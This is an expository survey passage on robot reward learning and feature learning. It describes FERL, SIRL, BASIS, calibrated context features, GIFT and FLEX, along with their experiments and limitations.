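In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) developed FERL, a method for robots that lack a feature the person cares about. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop and someone pushes the arm aside. If the estimated β is low, which is the sign described earlier of a missing feature, the robot asks for feature traces. To give one, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop, where the missing feature, closeness to the laptop, is highest, and moves it away until the distance seems safe.

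The person does not have to put numbers on anything. FERL assumes only that the feature falls along each trace, and trains a neural network φ to reproduce that order. The model's probability that state s has a higher value than state s′ is

P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

A trace of 31 states contains 465 pairs, so ten traces of that length give 4,650 comparisons. Each comparison is between two states on the same trace, so FERL also trains the network to give all the starting states the same value, and all the final states the same value. For more complicated features, the person can specify that a trace starts or ends partway along the scale.

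The robot adds the new feature to its linear reward with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to adjust that weight. Demonstrations could in principle teach the same feature, but good ones stay away from the laptop. The traces start above the laptop, so they include the states that the person wants the robot to avoid.

### FERL compared with deep IRL

Bobu and colleagues taught six features to a real robot arm with seven joints. They compared each learned feature with the true formula at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for height above the table and for distance from the laptop. They also taught one feature with the laptop in several places and tested it with the laptop in a new location. The hardest feature penalised passing between two objects, and the network learned only its general shape. It captured the details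 when it received only the nine relevant coordinates instead of 27.

The choice of inputs mattered for other features too. When the network received both positions and orientations, it sometimes relied on accidental correlations between them, so Bobu and colleagues gave it only one of the two. An automatic rule chose correctly between them about 85 per cent of the time.

The experiments compared rewards learned by FERL and by deep maximum entropy IRL on three tasks in which the robot knew two features and lacked a third. The deep IRL network also received the known features. It learned from demonstrations chosen to be informative, which contained more recorded states than FERL's traces. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data, and its error fell as the number of traces grew to ten. Deep IRL's error showed no such trend. FERL's rewards also led to better paths between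 100 random pairs of starting points and goals.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were far more accurate than an untrained network's and not significantly worse than an expert's. When only one feature was missing, rewards using these features outperformed deep IRL, even though deep IRL learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

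Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, made the problem harder by starting the robot with no features, so the teacher had to supply every one before giving one to three demonstrations. With an expert's traces, FERL outperformed deep IRL when the true reward combined two or three features, but the two methods produced equally good paths when the reward depended only on height above the table. With traces from the 12 novices, FERL had no reliable advantage. The evidence for FERL is therefore strongest when a single feature is missing from an otherwise adequate list.

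In both studies, the researchers told people which features to teach, but someone who wants the robot to move "comfortably" may not know how to demonstrate that. Bobu and colleagues also expect people to find discontinuous features, such as constraints, cumbersome to teach. FERL's training rule adds to the difficulty because it treats the earlier state in each pair from a trace as having the higher feature value. If a feature drops from 1 to 0 halfway along a trace of 31 states, 225 of the 465 pairs actually have equal values, so the network tends to learn a slope instead of a step.

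### Learning features from similarity judgements

FERL requires people to name each feature and demonstrate it separately. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead shows a person three trajectories and asks which two are most similar. The person may judge two paths similar because both keep the cup low and far from the laptop, even if they go round opposite sides of the table. People can therefore indicate which differences matter without listing them.

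The method trains a network φ that turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, and measures the distance d between two trajectories as the squared distance between their lists. If the person picks A and B as the similar pair and C as the odd one out, the loss is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0) + max(d(B, A) − d(B, C) + α, 0).

The loss is zero once A and B are closer to each other than either is to C, by a margin of at least α. For example, suppose α is 1 and the network maps A, B and C to the numbers 0, 1 and 3. The loss is zero if the person pairs A with B, but 4 if the person pairs B with C. In the second case, training moves B and C closer together or A farther away.

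In the larger of two simulations, each trajectory of a robot arm had 2,037 numbers, while the simulated person cared about only four features. Bobu and colleagues trained the network on similarity questions, then used its output to learn 20 new preferences from comparisons between trajectories. They held out these preferences and some of the comparisons for the test, but used the same kinds of objects as in training.

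With 1,000 similarity questions, the features led to more accurate rewards than features from an autoencoder or from networks trained on other people's preferences. With 100, they did no better than chance on the arm unless the network was first trained as an autoencoder, and even then they only matched the autoencoder's features. An untrained network often gave better features than one trained on preferences. Someone's preference about the laptop gives no information about features that person ignores, and the network may fit accidental correlations instead.

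Bobu and colleagues asked ten people 100 similarity questions each about a robot arm whose reward depended on two features. A network trained on the answers predicted those features with about half the error of an untrained one. When they left one person's answers out of training at a time, the network also helped to learn that person's preferences, but the benefit was much smaller than in simulation.

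Some participants found it hard to weigh the two features against each other. Suppose path A is low and near the laptop, B is low and far from it, and C is high and far from it. Whether B is more like A or C depends on which feature matters more, so the answer partly reflects the person's preference. Bobu and colleagues also explained the two features to participants beforehand, so the study does not show whether the questions can uncover features that nobody has identified.

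### Learning features from earlier tasks

A robot may already have learned to perform other tasks in the same environment. Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, use that experience in a method called BASIS. It first trains an agent with reinforcement learning on several tasks with known rewards. One network learns features φ that all the tasks share, and each task has its own weights w:

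reward = w·φ(s, a), value of an action = w·ψ(s, a).

Here the successor features ψ(s, a) are the feature expectations after taking action a in state s. When an expert demonstrates a new task, BASIS starts with random weights and the existing φ and ψ. It then adjusts the weights so that the expert's actions have high values. It also adjusts ψ, which depends on how the agent behaves, but leaves φ fixed.

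Abdulhai and colleagues tested BASIS on a grid world, a simulated motorway and a simulated roundabout. BASIS recovered rewards up to ten times as accurately as IRL methods pretrained on other IRL problems, and it needed fewer than 100 demonstrated trajectories. The expert's task was held out from pretraining, but the states and dynamics stayed the same.

Training on known rewards avoids collecting demonstrations for the earlier tasks, but it requires a simulator and someone to write those rewards. The features may also leave out anything that none of the earlier tasks rewarded.

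### Letting context change a feature's importance

The importance of a feature can depend on the situation. Distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot but hardly matters when it is off. As with speed and police cars, separate terms for heat and distance cannot express this.

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) handle this with calibrated features, which take an ordinary feature and the full state and return an adjusted value between 0 and 1. Suppose the adjusted value for the stove is closeness times heat, each on a scale from 0 to 1. At a closeness of 0.8, it is 0 with the stove off, 0.4 at half heat and 0.8 at full heat. With a weight of −2, the penalties are 0, 0.8 and 1.6. Someone who worries less about the stove can use the same calibrated feature with a weight of −1.

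Nobody has to write this formula, because a network learns the feature from a person's answers. The person compares two states and says in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, such as keeping its distance from the stove. They can also say that the states are equal, which is essential for showing that distance stops mattering when the stove is off. The network learns from these answers with the same probability formula as FERL. The person then answers a second set of questions, about which state they prefer overall, and these answers determine the weights.

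Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robot tasks.

| Object the robot carries | Features | Context that changes their importance |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Distances from stove and laptop, height above table | Stove heat, weight of block |
| Cup | Distances from stove and laptop, angle of cup | Stove heat, fullness of cup |
| Utensil | Distances from stove and person, whether it points at the person | Stove heat, sharpness of utensil |

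The rival networks learned shared features from the preferences of 1, 10, 25 or 50 simulated people. Both approaches received 100 questions for learning features when context affected one feature, and 300 when it affected all three. The researchers measured how accurately each approach learned ten new preferences. Calibrated features needed a tenth as many preference questions to reach the same accuracy. With five to ten preference questions, they were up to 15 per cent more accurate than the best rival. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features.

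The tenfold saving does not include the questions used to learn the features. If 10 preference questions can replace 100, and both methods first use 100 questions to learn features, learning one preference takes 110 questions instead of 200. Learning ten preferences that share the same calibrated features takes 200 instead of 1,100. The method therefore saves a larger share of the questions when people reuse the features.

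These tests held out preferences and a fifth of the states. The stove, laptop and person stayed in fixed positions, so the results do not cover new objects or layouts. The method also needs someone to supply the ordinary features. In the tests with one affected feature, it assumed that the user knew which one. Even then, some learned features varied with distance when the stove was off or the cup was empty, probably because randomly chosen questions rarely covered those cases.

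Twelve people then taught the method their own preferences about the utensil, answering 100 questions for each of two features. They rated the calibrated features significantly higher than the original ones after as few as 25 questions. Ratings improved again at 50 and then levelled off. These ratings measure whether people felt that the robot had understood them, because there was no true reward to compare with. Six of the 12 had the same general preference about distance from a person and the other six had five different ones, so features learned from a group may not suit an individual.

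### Mapping new objects to familiar ones

Suppose a robot learns to pack a paintbrush and then has to pack for an art class from a table that holds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. A reward based on the paintbrush's distance from the bag is undefined for the clay. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to address this problem without changing the learned reward.

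The language model, GPT-4o, first compares the person's demonstrations with ordinary movements in the same scenes and describes the likely intent, such as packing art supplies. In a new scene, it matches each object to a training object that serves the same purpose, or marks it as irrelevant. If GPT-4o matches the clay to the paintbrush, the program calculates the clay's distance from the bag and uses it as the value of the paintbrush feature. The match changes only which object the feature refers to, so a feature that varies smoothly as the robot moves will still do so.

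Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects, using different objects in the training and test scenes. They measured how often the reward picked the better of two trajectories. The other methods they tested matched objects by appearance, by description, or with a language model that was not given the intent. GIFT did 20 per cent better than the next best method on the two harder tasks, packing a bag and storing things in a drawer, and 7 per cent better on the two easier ones, keeping liquids away from sensitive objects and sweeping paper away from a spill. Matching by appearance wrongly matched a paintbrush with a broomstick, and matching by description wrongly matched it with a toothbrush.

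On a real robot, GIFT also favoured the right objects, choosing clay as an art supply and a phone as a valuable. The robot chose from only four trajectories in each case, one per object, so this was a limited test of planning. All the tests used written descriptions of the objects, and Amin and colleagues warn that a robot's own descriptions may contain errors.

They also prove a bound on the error that matching introduces, for a reward that changes gradually as objects become less similar. The bound is

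L × sum over steps of (1 − K),

where K is the similarity between a state and its match, from 0 to 1, and L limits how quickly the reward can change with similarity. In the experiments, however, the language model made only yes-or-no judgements, so K is 1 for every object it considers relevant. The bound then assumes that matched objects deserve exactly the same reward. It also measures the error relative to the learned reward applied directly to the new objects, and that reward may itself be wrong.

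### Editing the feature list with language

GIFT keeps the feature list fixed. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (October 2026) describes FLEX, a method that changes the list when a person types a correction. A language model can add a feature, generalise an existing one or remove one that no longer matters. It writes each new feature as code but, unlike in GRACE, does not write the whole reward. Maximum entropy IRL learns the feature weights from demonstrations.

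If someone says "Don't burn yourself on the stove", FLEX might add distance from the stove as a feature, generalise it to distance from any heat source, and remove distance from the fridge. The first test used seven small navigation problems that required different combinations of these edits. In the table, a reward of 1 corresponds to the best possible path and 0 to the worst.

| Edits needed | Can only add features | Can only remove features from a long list | Rewrites the list in one step | FLEX |
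|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Remove | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and remove | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Remove and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The researchers built these problems around FLEX's edits, so it is unsurprising that methods that lacked some of them did worse. Rewriting the list in one step is a more informative comparison, because that method could make any change. It was much less consistent, which suggests that dividing the work into separate questions helped the language model. In separate trials, FLEX made the wrong edit 8.6 per cent of the time when adding, 5.7 per cent when generalising and 3.8 per cent when removing. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would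 involve at least one error.

A second test used a simulated robot arm and five corrections in a row, with different objects at each stage. In one sequence, the robot learns to keep coffee away from a laptop. A phone then appears beside the laptop, and the robot avoids both, although it has no feature for the phone. The missing feature becomes apparent only when the laptop is gone and the robot carries the coffee over the phone. FLEX can then generalise the laptop feature to all electronic devices.

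This test held out later stages with changed objects. FLEX usually learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated misleading features. Each object came with a list of properties. The laptop and the phone were both "metal" and "electronic", so demonstrations of avoiding them would fit either property equally well. A sentence about spilling coffee helps the language model choose "electronic", which matters if there is a metal spoon on the table. However, a new device would get no protection if its list didn't include "electronic".

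Twelve people also typed corrections while watching a simulated arm. Researchers told them which preference to teach, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The participants rated how well each method completed the task, understood their intent and left other behaviour unchanged. FLEX scored significantly higher on all three than the method that only adds features. Compared with the method that only removes features, the difference was significant only for understanding intent. In a separate test, FLEX learned the right rewards from these corrections and an expert's demonstrations on a real arm.

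Language models are well suited to such widely shared preferences. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that FLEX fails when preferences are personal or counterintuitive. Such preferences may be common, given how much people differed about the utensil. FLEX used GPT-4o. Newer models would probably make fewer editing errors, but even a much better model cannot reliably guess an unusual preference that the person has not expressed.
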